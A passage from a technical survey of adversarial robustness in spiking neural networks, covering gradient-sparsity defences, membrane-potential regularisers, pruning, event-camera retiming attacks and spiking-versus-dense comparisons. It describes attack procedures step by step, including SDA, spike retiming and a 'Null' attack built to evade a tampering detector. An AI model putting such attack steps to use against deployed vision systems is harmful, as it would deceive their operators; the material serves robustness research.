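The table shows TGO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 16-layer wide residual SNN, with a budget of 8/255 and PGD steps of 0.01.

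| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary with TGO | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 88.2% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 24.8% | 20.1% |

TGO alone gave almost no protection against a 40-step attack. When TGO was combined with adversarial training, its advantage shrank from 21 points at seven steps to seven points at 40, and accuracy was still falling. On CIFAR-100, an 11-layer network trained with both had 6.6% accuracy after 40 steps, slightly less than the 7.5% with adversarial training alone.

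Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared TGO with the sparse-gradient penalty on CIFAR-100, training both models adversarially and attacking them with Auto-PGD. After seven attack steps, accuracy was 18.9% with TGO and 14.5% with the penalty, but after 40 steps it was 7.5% and 7.2%. The attack averaged three gradients per step to deal with TGO's noise, and averaging more might have eliminated the remaining difference.

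Testing the two parts of TGO separately gives the clearest evidence about sparse gradients. The test used 11-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100 with a regularised form of adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 67.8% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Threshold penalty | 61.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Noise | 68.1% | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| Both | 63.3% | 33.8% | 9.3% |

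The threshold penalty, the part of TGO meant to make gradients sparse, improved accuracy under a one-step attack but not under a 40-step attack. It also lowered clean accuracy by more than six points. Nearly all of TGO's remaining advantage under the 40-step attack came from the noise.

The experimental settings list the attack's budget, step size and number of iterations, but not the surrogate gradient the attacker used. This omission matters more for TGO than for most defences, because the threshold penalty moves membrane potentials into a range where many surrogate gradients are close to zero.

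### Regularising the distribution of potentials

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, control the spread of membrane potentials across each channel of the network instead of penalising individual neurons. They treat the potentials as roughly Gaussian, with mean μ relative to the threshold and standard deviation σ. The share that falls within a distance γ of the threshold is then

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

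where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Training adds the average Ω, multiplied by a weight, to the classification loss. In their main tests γ is 1, the distance at which their triangular surrogate becomes zero, so Ω is the share of neurons that pass a gradient. If the potentials have a mean of 0.5 below the threshold and a standard deviation of 0.5, Ω is 84%. Changing both values to 1 lowers it to 48%. Training did move the potentials in this direction, with lower means and more spread.

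The table compares Jiang and colleagues' reported results for MPD-SGR and the sparse-gradient penalty. The networks had 11 layers and eight time steps, and the PGD attack used seven steps with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Sparse-gradient penalty | 91.0% | 31.7% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | MPD-SGR | 91.6% | 47.6% | 20.6% |
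| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Sparse-gradient penalty | 88.3% | 44.3% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | MPD-SGR | 90.7% | 59.3% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Sparse-gradient penalty | 61.3% | 23.1% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | MPD-SGR | 69.6% | 39.5% | 22.2% |

MPD-SGR was more accurate with and without an attack. (The paper's supplement gives 90.7%, not 91.6%, as the clean accuracy for ordinary training on CIFAR-10.) But seven attack steps are too few to establish its lead under attack, since TGO's advantage shrank by two thirds between seven and 40 steps.

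The regulariser also directly reduces the number of neurons visible to an attacker who uses the training surrogate. Jiang and colleagues tried three other surrogates, but apparently trained a new network for each, since the clean accuracies differ. Their experiment therefore tests whether the regulariser works with different training surrogates, but not whether one trained network withstands an attacker who switches surrogates.

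They did attack finished networks with a second gradient, based on firing rates. On CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, accuracy under FGSM was 34.5% with the basic gradient and 21.3% with the rate-based one. The claimed lead of 18 points over the sparse-gradient penalty uses the 34.5% figure. With 21.3% instead, the lead would be at most about five points if the penalised network kept at least the 16.2% accuracy it had in the original comparison.

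Jiang and colleagues conclude from a five-part checklist that there is no gradient masking. One of the tests requires a random search, which they did not run, as with HIRE-SNN. For another test, they report that accuracy fell to chance at large perturbation budgets, but an effective attack with full access to the model should push accuracy well below chance.

Noise tests provide evidence that MPD-SGR, like the sparse-gradient penalty, makes a real change to the network's function. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, MPD-SGR had 53.0% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for the sparse-gradient penalty and 24.7% for an SNN with only a penalty on its weights. The ASSG comparison did not include MPD-SGR or TGO, so it is an open question whether this result carries over to a long adaptive attack.

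### Networks with naturally sparse gradients

Some SNNs have partly sparse gradients even when they aren't trained to have them. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* examined spiking residual networks that had no designed defence. In their residual blocks, measured gradient sparsity ranged from 29.0% for the neurons' surrogate gradients to 37.9% for the gradients from max pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so only that position receives a gradient. The study attributes the networks' resilience to this sparsity and reports a clear trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

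However, zero gradients inside a network need not produce zero gradients at the pixels. In a 3 × 3 convolution, each pixel collects gradients from nine positions. If 38% of these gradients were zero at random, all nine would be zero for only about one pixel in 6,000, and for fewer with several channels. Another argument in the study is that sparse gradients hinder the attacker's optimisation, but this could also be true of a network that is just as fragile as any other. Max pooling also makes gradients sparse in dense networks, so spikes are not the only possible cause.

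Sparse gradients reduce accuracy by widely varying amounts, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues' penalty lowered clean accuracy by five to seven points when added to adversarial training, but by less than one point in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial training at the full budget had already lowered those networks' clean accuracy to 78.7%, which may have left less room for a further drop.

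### Pruned connections

Pruning sets weights to zero, but this rarely makes the input gradient sparse. In a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 filters, each pixel value feeds up to 576 connections. Removing 90% of them at random leaves about 58, so the pixel still affects the output. However, pruning can lower the gradient's L1 norm, for the same reason that sparse weights protected the linear classifier under an L∞ limit.

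*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo et al., 2018) reported that moderate pruning made dense networks more robust, while excessive pruning made them less robust. A simple model shows why robustness can rise and then fall. Suppose a classifier adds up 100 pixel values, each measured from the midpoint between two classes. Ten informative pixels average 0.06 in the direction of the correct class, and the other 90, which are weak, average 0.02. Each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the effect of pruning the weak pixels first.

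| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 32% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 72% |

The attack can shift each pixel by 0.031, which is more than a weak pixel contributes but less than an informative one. Pruning therefore helps while it removes weak pixels and starts to hurt when it reaches informative ones. The point at which it starts to hurt depends on how useful information is spread over the weights, so there is no reason to expect the same pruning percentage in every network. Pruning that selects weights by size alone may also remove informative connections early.

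In an SNN, pruning also changes the input to each neuron, and so its distance from the threshold. A surrogate that worked well on the original network may work poorly on the pruned one, which would make pruning appear to improve robustness. This problem applies to the networks in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), which aims to make SNNs both robust and sparsely connected. An attack that uses only the network's outputs is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a surrogate. Gradient attacks need many steps, since ASSG was still finding new adversarial examples after hundreds of them. An evaluator would have to retune the surrogate and run the attacks to convergence at every level of pruning to locate the turning point in an SNN.

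## Attacks on spike timing and event-camera data

Most of the attacks described so far change the brightness of pixels in a still image. In an event camera, each pixel independently reports an event when the light falling on it changes. An event has a position, a time and a polarity, which is positive if the pixel became brighter and negative if it became darker. An attacker adds events, deletes them or moves them in time.

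### Budgets for events

An SNN usually receives events sorted into time bins. An integer grid stores how many events of each polarity occurred at each pixel in each bin, while a binary grid stores only whether any occurred. Most neuromorphic chips accept only binary input, according to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*.

An L∞ budget is of little use for measuring attacks on a binary grid, because every change is from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A budget of 8/255 therefore permits no change, and a budget of 1 permits any input. It also doesn't measure how far a spike moves in time. Moving a spike by one bin and moving it to the other end of the recording both change two entries by 1. Robust accuracy at 8/255 on photographs therefore doesn't carry over to event data.

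Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, use three budgets that suit attacks on timing:

- the largest shift of any one spike, in bins;
- the sum of all the shifts;
- the number of spikes that move.

Their attacker can't add or delete spikes, move them to another pixel or change their polarity. Each pixel therefore keeps the same number of spikes over the whole recording, although the number in a given bin can change.

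### Two spikes, together and apart

Suppose a LIF neuron has a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1, and receives two spikes, each through a connection with a weight of 0.55. If the spikes arrive together, the potential reaches 1.10 and the neuron fires. The table shows the potential after the second spike when they arrive at different times.

| Steps between the spikes | Leak factor 0.9 | Leak factor 0.5 | No leak |
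|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10, fires | 1.10, fires | 1.10, fires |
| 1 | 1.05, fires | 0.83, silent | 1.10, fires |
| 2 | 0.996, silent | 0.69, silent | 1.10, fires |

An attacker can silence the leaky neuron by delaying one spike by two steps, without changing the number of input spikes. More leak makes the neuron easier to silence this way, even though Sharmin and colleagues proposed leak as a source of robustness. Without leak, the neuron still fires, but later, which may affect the neurons it feeds.

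### Adding and deleting spikes

Early attacks showed that event data were vulnerable. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (2021) shifted the times of existing events and added new ones. *DVS-Attacks* (2021) modified the sequence of events sent to the SNN and used noise filters as a defence.

The sparse dynamic attack (SDA), from the same work as the potential-dependent surrogate gradient, tries to fool an SNN by changing as few entries of a binary grid as possible. It works in two stages:

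1. It computes the gradient and keeps the entries where the only possible change, from 0 to 1 or back, should reduce the correct class's lead.
2. From these it takes the entries with the largest gradients, measures how much changing them actually affects the loss, and adds the useful changes until the network errs.
3. It then sorts the changes by their measured effect and uses a binary search to remove those the attack doesn't need.

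The first two steps form the generation stage, and the third is the reduction stage. SDA depends less on the surrogate gradient because it measures the real loss and uses the gradient only to find candidates. On CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded as events, SDA succeeded on 82% of inputs while changing 0.24% of the pixels.

Attacks can also act directly on individual events without first sorting them into a grid. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% success rate for such an attack on several event-recognition benchmarks.

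### Moving spikes without changing their number

Retiming is harder to optimise than adding or deleting spikes, because two spikes from the same pixel can't occupy the same bin. Yu and colleagues' attack assumes full access to the network and repeats the following steps 20 or 40 times:

1. Give each spike a probability of moving to each permitted bin.
2. Sort the possible moves by probability and carry them out in order, skipping any move into an occupied bin, until the budget runs out.
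3. Run the SNN on the resulting input.
4. Compute the gradient as if each spike had been spread over the bins according to its probabilities, and use it to update them.

The network always receives a permitted input, and only the backward pass uses the smooth version. When Yu and colleagues also used the smooth version in the forward pass during the search, the attack's success rate in one test fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

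They tested directly trained SNNs on CIFAR10-DVS, DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) and N-MNIST (moving MNIST digits), with ten time bins per recording. The table gives success rates for one network, VGGSNN, on the DVS-Gesture recordings that it classified correctly before the attack.

| Budget | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Any spike can move, by one bin at most | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| Shifts add up to 8,000 bins at most | 98.5% | 55.0% |
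| 1,000 spikes can move | 55.8% | 21.6% |
| 2,000 spikes can move | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 4,000 spikes can move | 98.9% | 67.4% |

On the other two datasets, one-bin shifts succeeded on at least 98.9% of binary inputs for every network. The main claim is a success rate of over 90% on DVS-Gesture from moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. This holds for one of the three networks, which reached 90.9% with 2,000 moves, about 1.2% of the spikes. The other two reached 87.2% and 67.9%.

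On an integer grid, these budgets treat the whole count stored in one entry as one "spike". Moving five events together therefore uses as much of the budget as moving one, so the budget understates the change to the camera's data. Integer grids were still more robust than binary ones under nearly every budget, at similar clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to counts changing more smoothly than on/off values when events shift.

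They describe the attack as staying within a sensor's natural timing errors, but this is doubtful with ten bins, because each bin covers a tenth of the recording and the event camera they cite has a latency of 15 microseconds. A tiny shift could move an event into the next bin if it were already close to the edge, but the attack isn't limited to such events. The number of bins also affects the results under the other budgets. With 40 bins instead of ten, 4,000 moves fooled VGGSNN on only 13.3% of binary gesture recordings, partly because finer bins contain more spikes in total, so the budget covers a smaller share of them.

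Yu and colleagues also compared retiming with SDA at equal budgets and found retiming often stronger on DVS-Gesture and N-MNIST. However, they counted a moved spike as one change, though it alters two entries of the grid, while each entry altered by SDA also counted as one. When each move is counted as two altered entries, SDA was stronger in eight of the nine comparisons their binary results allow. On CIFAR10-DVS, for example, retiming succeeded on 26% of inputs with 1,000 moves, while SDA succeeded on 91% with 2,000 altered entries. Retiming is useful to an attacker mainly because it preserves spike counts.

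### Filters and adversarial training

Filters that remove isolated or rapid events are a common way to clean up event data. Yu and colleagues tested three of these filters on binary DVS-Gesture, applying each at random with a set probability. Smoothing over time with a probability of 10% lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 84.0%, but the retiming attack still succeeded 97.1% of the time at 4,000 moves. Smoothing every recording over neighbouring pixels cut the attack's success rate to 3.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 22.9%.

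The same 10% smoothing over time cut SDA's success rate from 100% to 35.5%. The filter alters only one recording in ten, so it can't by itself undo two thirds of the attacks. Its randomness probably disrupted SDA's search, which relies on comparing the loss before and after each change. Averaging over several runs might restore the attack, as it did against other random defences.

Adversarial training worked better but greatly reduced clean accuracy. The table compares ordinary training with training on inputs retimed by at most 8,000 bins in total. The results are for VGGSNN on integer grids, and the attack success rates for ordinary training were converted to robust accuracy.

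| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| Shifts of one bin at most | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Shifts adding up to 8,000 bins | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| 4,000 moves | 30.9% | 55.6% |

On binary grids, the same training reduced clean accuracy to 48.3% and left only 6.3% under either of the last two attacks.

The adversarially trained network's reported accuracy under attack may be too high. It rose from 40.6% to 43.4% when the limit on each shift rose from one bin to three. Every one-bin attack is also permitted under the three-bin limit, so the three-bin search must have missed some adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues trained and tested with the same family of attacks, so testing with a different search method would be a useful check.

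### Timing that a network cannot see

A network that receives only coarse time bins can't respond to timing shifts within a bin. Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, use this to hide attacks. They consider a system in which a component such as a tampering detector receives coarse event counts, while the classifier receives finer bins. Their attack, Null, moves events only between fine bins inside the same coarse window. The coarse counts stay exactly the same, so a detector that relies on them can't detect the attack.

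If a coarse window contains S fine bins, keeping its total fixed leaves S − 1 of the S values free. In the main tests the free share was 87.5%, which corresponds to eight fine bins per window. The table gives success rates on DVS-Gesture when Null could move up to 10% of the events.

| Classifier | Spiking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional SNN | yes | 81.6% |
| Spiking residual network | yes | 34.1% |
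| Transformer | no | 51.0% |
| Gated recurrent network (GRU) | no | 98.7% |

The GRU, a conventional network that processes its input step by step, was easier to fool than either SNN. Sensitivity to timing therefore comes from using fine timing and doesn't require spikes. Yu and colleagues' results on N-MNIST also count against their view that retiming exploits SNNs more effectively than dense networks. A joint attack on six networks with binary grids and a total shift of 500 bins succeeded 93% to 97% of the time against the three dense networks and 28% to 51% of the time against the three SNNs. However, the attack may not have been equally strong against each network, and the gap closed at larger budgets.

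Dipu and colleagues also tested a classifier that received only the coarse counts. It was 93.8% accurate on clean recordings, and the attack did not change its outputs. Even a better search could not change them by shifting events within a window, but an attacker who doesn't need to avoid detection can move events between windows.

Adding views with different windows makes an attack harder to hide. As Dipu and colleagues required the attack to stay invisible to more views, the free share fell from 87.5% to 75.0% and then 62.5%, and the attack's success rate against the convolutional SNN fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then 37.2%. These constraints help a system that checks for tampering, but they don't make the classifier itself more robust.

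### An exhaustive test on speech

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but researchers can test every possible change when the set is small enough. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, did this for an SNN that recognises 35 spoken commands. The network's input comes from a model of the inner ear, whose output Dikmen sorted into 5-millisecond bins. Each permitted change moves one count to the bin before or after, within the same frequency feature. Dikmen tested all 725,070 such changes to 100 recordings.

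The network classified 84 of the 100 recordings correctly. Making one randomly chosen change to each recording raises its expected accuracy to 84.5%, because more changes corrected an error (9,031) than caused one (5,157). But 13 of the 84 correctly classified recordings had at least one change that made the network err, so its accuracy against an attacker who picks the worst change for each recording is exactly 71%.

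Five of the recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. Dikmen found no significant difference in vulnerability to early and late changes within a recording.

An incomplete search can miss many of the vulnerable recordings. With 100 tries per recording, random sampling would find about 7.6 of the 13 on average. Ranking the changes by surrogate gradient found seven or eight, depending on the ranking, which would put accuracy under attack at 76% or 77% instead of the 71% found by the complete search. One vulnerable recording had a single harmful change among 6,941. The rankings used only the gradient at the original input, so an iterative attack might do better.

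Dikmen repeated the test on two smaller SNNs that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies on the full validation set were 72.3% and 72.5%, but 3,564 changes altered the predicted class in the first network, compared with 18,566 in the second. Four recordings caused the difference. The second network still classified more recordings correctly under every change (70, compared with 67), so it ranked worse by number of harmful changes but better by worst-case accuracy.

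Moving one count by 5 milliseconds is a very small change, and Dikmen doesn't claim it matches the timing errors of a real sensor. The 71% figure is exact only for these 100 recordings and this set of changes. Larger shifts, or several at once, could lower it.

### Stored recordings and physical devices

Yu, Dipu, Dikmen and their colleagues all altered stored recordings, and the tests of SDA did too. An attacker in the field would need access to the data between the camera and the network to make the same changes, because it is difficult to retime a chosen event by a chosen amount from outside the camera.

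*Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021) ran its attacks on a neuromorphic chip, with high success rates. Adding and suppressing individual events requires control over the camera's output, so the paper also designed adversarial patches, which an attacker might produce by placing a flickering light in view of the camera, and tested them in simulation and on the chip. The chip tests used gestures from a stored dataset rather than live camera input.

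*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) attacked the sensor's input physically, using clothing with adversarial textures that deceived detectors in real-world scenes. The clothing changes which events the camera produces, so the attacker needs no access to the data. Event-based detectors can be conventional networks, so this result shows a weakness of event-based vision, not specifically of SNNs.

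## Spiking and dense networks compared on equal terms

Adaptive attacks defeated most of the SNNs described so far, but they defeat ordinary dense networks too, so SNNs could still be more robust. A fair test matches the two networks' architecture, training data, adversarial training and clean accuracy, then attacks both with the same perturbation budget and equal effort. Equal effort includes the extra runs needed to find a surrogate that works on the SNN, so the attack settings may differ.

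### Clean accuracy and training budget

Suppose an attack lowers a dense network's accuracy from 90% to 30% and an SNN's from 70% to 28%. The attack succeeds on 67% of the images that the dense network originally classified correctly, compared with 60% for the SNN. The SNN also loses fewer percentage points of accuracy (42 compared with 60). Both measures favour the SNN, although it is less accurate with and without the attack.

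Comparing robust accuracy avoids this error, but a network can gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, trained the same dense architecture, VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with different adversarial training budgets. The table shows the robust accuracy of each trained network under AutoAttack with a test budget of 8/255.

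| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 93.6% | 16.6% |
| 4/255 | 91.1% | 32.6% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 45.1% |

A spiking VGG11 with 85% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy would be 13 points more robust than the dense network trained at 2/255, but 15 points less robust than the dense network with the same clean accuracy.

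### Copying robust weights into a spiking network

To avoid the weak attacks that SNNs usually train on, Özdenizci and Legenstein do most of the adversarial training on a dense network, where ten PGD steps with exact gradients are affordable. They then convert it into an SNN:

1. They copy the dense network's weights and replace its ReLUs with integrate-and-fire neurons. The SNN receives exact pixel values and runs for eight time steps.
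2. They keep the learned scale and shift of each batch normalisation layer, which standardises the activity passing through it. They discard the stored means and variances, because spikes have different statistics, and estimate new ones during fine-tuning.
3. They set the thresholds layer by layer. Over 100 time steps, they record the summed inputs to a layer's neurons and use roughly the 99.7th percentile as its threshold. They then multiply every threshold by 0.3 (0.1 on CIFAR-100) so that more spikes get through.
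4. They fine-tune the weights and thresholds together for 60 epochs (80 on CIFAR-100), using the TRADES loss and a single-step attack with a budget of 2/255.

Each layer has one threshold, and training adjusts it by gradient descent. If s is a neuron's spike output and g is the surrogate gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is

∂L/∂V_th = −Σ g(V − V_th) · ∂L/∂s

where the sum runs over the layer's neurons and time steps. With their triangular surrogate, a neuron 0.2 below its threshold has g = 0.8. If a spike would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5, the neuron contributes 0.4 to the derivative, so training lowers the threshold and makes the spike more likely.

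The table shows how much each part of the method contributes on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is for 20-step PGD at 8/255 with many surrogates.

| Starting weights | Images used to train or fine-tune the SNN | Thresholds | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Clean and attacked | Trained | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Dense, ordinary training | Clean and attacked | Trained | 93.5% | 0.7% |
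| Dense, adversarial training | Clean only | Trained | 92.2% | 10.0% |
| Dense, adversarial training | Clean and attacked | Fixed | 91.1% | 11.5% |
| Dense, adversarial training | Clean and attacked | Trained | 92.1% | 13.2% |

Most of the robustness came from the dense network's weights. Fine-tuning on clean images alone kept 10.0 of the final 13.2 percentage points of robust accuracy. Training the thresholds added less than two points, and only 0.7 points under Auto-PGD.

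The results also count against the idea that sparser spiking makes a network more robust. Starting from a dense network trained with TRADES raised the SNN's robust accuracy from 13.2% to 19.7%, but Özdenizci and Legenstein found similar spike activity with and without this change.

### One surrogate or nineteen

Özdenizci and Legenstein attack each SNN with 19 different backward passes. Sixteen use triangular, exponential or rectangular surrogates of various widths and heights. The others pass the gradient through every neuron unchanged, use firing rates, or treat the neurons as ReLUs. An image counts as misclassified if any of the 19 attacks succeeds.

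The table compares the dense networks with the SNNs made from them. All the attacks are 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, whereas the dense networks were trained with a budget of 2/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples.

| Dataset and dense training | Dense, clean | SNN, clean | Dense, attacked | SNN, training surrogate | SNN, 19 backward passes |
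|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 93.6% | 92.1% | 21.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 92.1% | 91.4% | 32.9% | 62.0% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 92.7% | 91.5% | 27.5% | 49.9% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 74.9% | 70.0% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 73.9% | 67.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 72.6% | 67.1% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 8.9% |

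The SNNs appear 16 to 29 points more robust than the dense networks on CIFAR-10 when the attack uses only the training surrogate, but they are 8 to 13 points less robust when it uses all 19 backward passes. On CIFAR-100, they are both less robust and less accurate on clean inputs.

The attacker had 19 attempts on the SNN and one on the dense network, which may make the comparison unfair, and Özdenizci and Legenstein acknowledge that the two attacks are not equivalent. But the dense networks also did better when they faced the four attacks in AutoAttack. They kept 16.6% to 27.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a targeted version of Auto-PGD with the surrogate ensemble left the SNNs with 9.2% to 16.1%.

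Attacking with the training surrogate can also exaggerate differences between SNNs. Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their method with SNN-RAT, which combines adversarial training with the amplification penalty described earlier. Their SNN converted from a dense network with standard adversarial training was 8.6 points more robust than SNN-RAT under FGSM with the training surrogate, but 1.1 points more robust under the full ensemble. A narrow triangular surrogate reduced the TRADES-based SNN's accuracy to 51.0% but left SNN-RAT at 90.2%, almost its clean accuracy, so no single surrogate would have tested both fairly.

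### Attacks that miss the SNN's weaknesses

Adversarial examples transferred from a dense network can also make an SNN look more robust than it is. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for dense networks and the SNNs converted from them.

| Dataset and dense training | Dense, attack on itself | SNN, examples built on the dense network | SNN, attack on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 21.2% | 29.8% | 13.2% |
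| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.9% | 38.2% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 9.5% | 25.5% | 7.6% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 29.6% | 44.5% | 21.5% |

The SNNs appear 5 to 16 points more robust than the dense networks under the transferred examples, but they are less robust in every row when the attack targets them directly. These SNNs started from the weights of the dense networks used to build the examples. Attacks would probably transfer even less well between unrelated networks, which would make the SNNs look more robust than they do here.

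The converted SNN was more robust than its dense source to Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the SNN kept 50.2% accuracy after 5,000 queries, while the dense network kept 33.0%. But white-box attacks reduced the same SNN to 13.2%, so Square Attack missed many adversarial examples. An SNN's output changes in jumps, which may give a random search little information about which changes to the input help. The advantage could matter in practice if an attacker can make few queries and see only the network's outputs.

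### Standings on CIFAR-10

The table lists some of the strongest results for an L∞ budget of 8/255. They come from networks of different sizes under different attacks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Network | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense VGG11 | AutoAttack | 45.1% |
| Spiking VGG11, converted from the dense one | 20-step PGD, 19 backward passes | 26.9% |
| Spiking ResNet-18 | 40-step Auto-PGD, best of seven surrogates | about 29% |
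| Spiking ResNet-19 with sparse-gradient penalty | 100-step ASSG | about 18% or 23% |

The dense VGG11 is fairly small and was trained without extra images. The spiking ResNet-18 is the adversarially trained SNN from Xu and colleagues. Its training used 10 million generated images, and its clean accuracy was only 66.8%. The last row has two values because it is unclear which images the attack success rate covers.

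The randomised SNNs described earlier have higher reported figures, up to 48.9%, but only under short attacks that averaged few gradients. Liu and colleagues' 29.0% also came from an attack that had not converged.

The best credible result for an SNN without added randomness is therefore just under 30%, about 15 points below a modest dense network. The best dense networks are probably further ahead. Xu and colleagues describe the method they used to train their ResNet-18 as state of the art for dense networks. ASSG, the adaptive surrogate attack, might also lower the first two SNN figures.

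The two VGG11 networks are the closest match in the table. Under 20-step PGD, the dense one kept 53.4% accuracy, almost twice as much as the SNN converted from it. But the dense network was trained on perturbations of 8/255, while the SNN was fine-tuned with only 2/255 because larger perturbations made fine-tuning unstable. The SNN may have lost some of its inherited robustness at that stage. The gap is good evidence that current methods produce SNNs that are less robust than dense networks, but it doesn't prove that spiking itself is the cause.

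An SNN can also benefit from extra data indirectly, through weights converted from a dense network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* converts dense networks that, for CIFAR-10, had been trained on additional images with machine-generated labels. The SNN keeps this benefit even if it is fine-tuned only on the standard images. If it were compared with an SNN trained from scratch on the standard set, part of the gain attributed to conversion would come from the extra data.

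### Object detectors that fail differently

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and labels them, so an attack can remove boxes or make them wrong. Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking detectors and the dense detectors they derive from in *Fluently Lying*. Their main comparison is between EMS-YOLO, a spiking network trained directly with surrogate gradients, and YOLOv3-tiny, a dense detector. The two share a training pipeline and dataset, and EMS-YOLO's detection head derives from YOLOv3-tiny's, but they have different backbones (the layers that extract features from the image).

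Kang and Baek measure accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), counting a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. On clean images, EMS-YOLO scored 0.528 and YOLOv3-tiny scored 0.468. The attack lowers the detector's total confidence, which should make boxes disappear. The table shows the losses at a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Attack | Detections lost | mAP lost |
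|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny, dense | PGD, 10 steps | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| SpikeYOLO, spiking | PGD, 10 steps | 85.6% | 91.1% |
| EMS-YOLO, spiking | PGD, 10 steps | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| EMS-YOLO, spiking | Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Neither EMS-YOLO nor YOLOv3-tiny was robust under 10-step PGD. YOLOv3-tiny, the dense detector, found almost nothing, while EMS-YOLO still drew 71% as many boxes, nearly all of them wrong. A safety monitor that raises an alarm when the number of detections drops would catch YOLOv3-tiny's failure but could miss EMS-YOLO's.

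Spiking alone doesn't explain the difference, because the other three spiking detectors mostly lost their detections, like the dense ones. Kang and Baek point out that only EMS-YOLO meets three hardware constraints: binary spikes, no multiplication and no dense matrix computation. They acknowledge that they can't tell from one such detector whether these constraints cause the failure.

Weaknesses in the attack explain much of the pattern. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of EMS-YOLO's detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Total confidence and the number of boxes are slightly different measures, but such a large reversal suggests that the search at 8/255 worked poorly. When Kang and Baek ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps, EMS-YOLO lost 89.0% of its detections, much like the other detectors.

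Kang and Baek reject gradient masking as an explanation because transferred examples had almost no effect, more PGD steps removed more detections, and an attack that also disturbed the membrane potentials raised EMS-YOLO's accuracy loss from 92.0% to 94.4%. These tests show that the gradients carry some information, but not that a ten-step attack used it well. The membrane attack is adapted to SNNs, and Auto-PGD is a stronger search than PGD, but they leave a full adaptive evaluation to later work. Their result is a useful warning about monitors that count detections, but it gives no reason to consider spiking detectors more robust.

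### Low transfer and mixed ensembles

Adversarial examples often transfer poorly between SNNs and dense networks, which suggests combining the two in an ensemble. Xu and colleagues measured transfer between 12 undefended CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. The table gives the highest success rate among four attacks for each direction of transfer, at an L∞ budget of 0.031. ViT-L/16 is a large vision transformer.

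| Network A | Network B | Built on A, tested on B | Built on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense VGG-16 | Converted spiking VGG-16 | 98.6% | 73.7% |
| Dense VGG-16 | Directly trained spiking VGG-16 | 65.4% | 44.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | Directly trained spiking ResNet | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | Dense VGG-16 | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| Directly trained spiking ResNet | Converted spiking VGG-16 | 17.1% | 13.6% |

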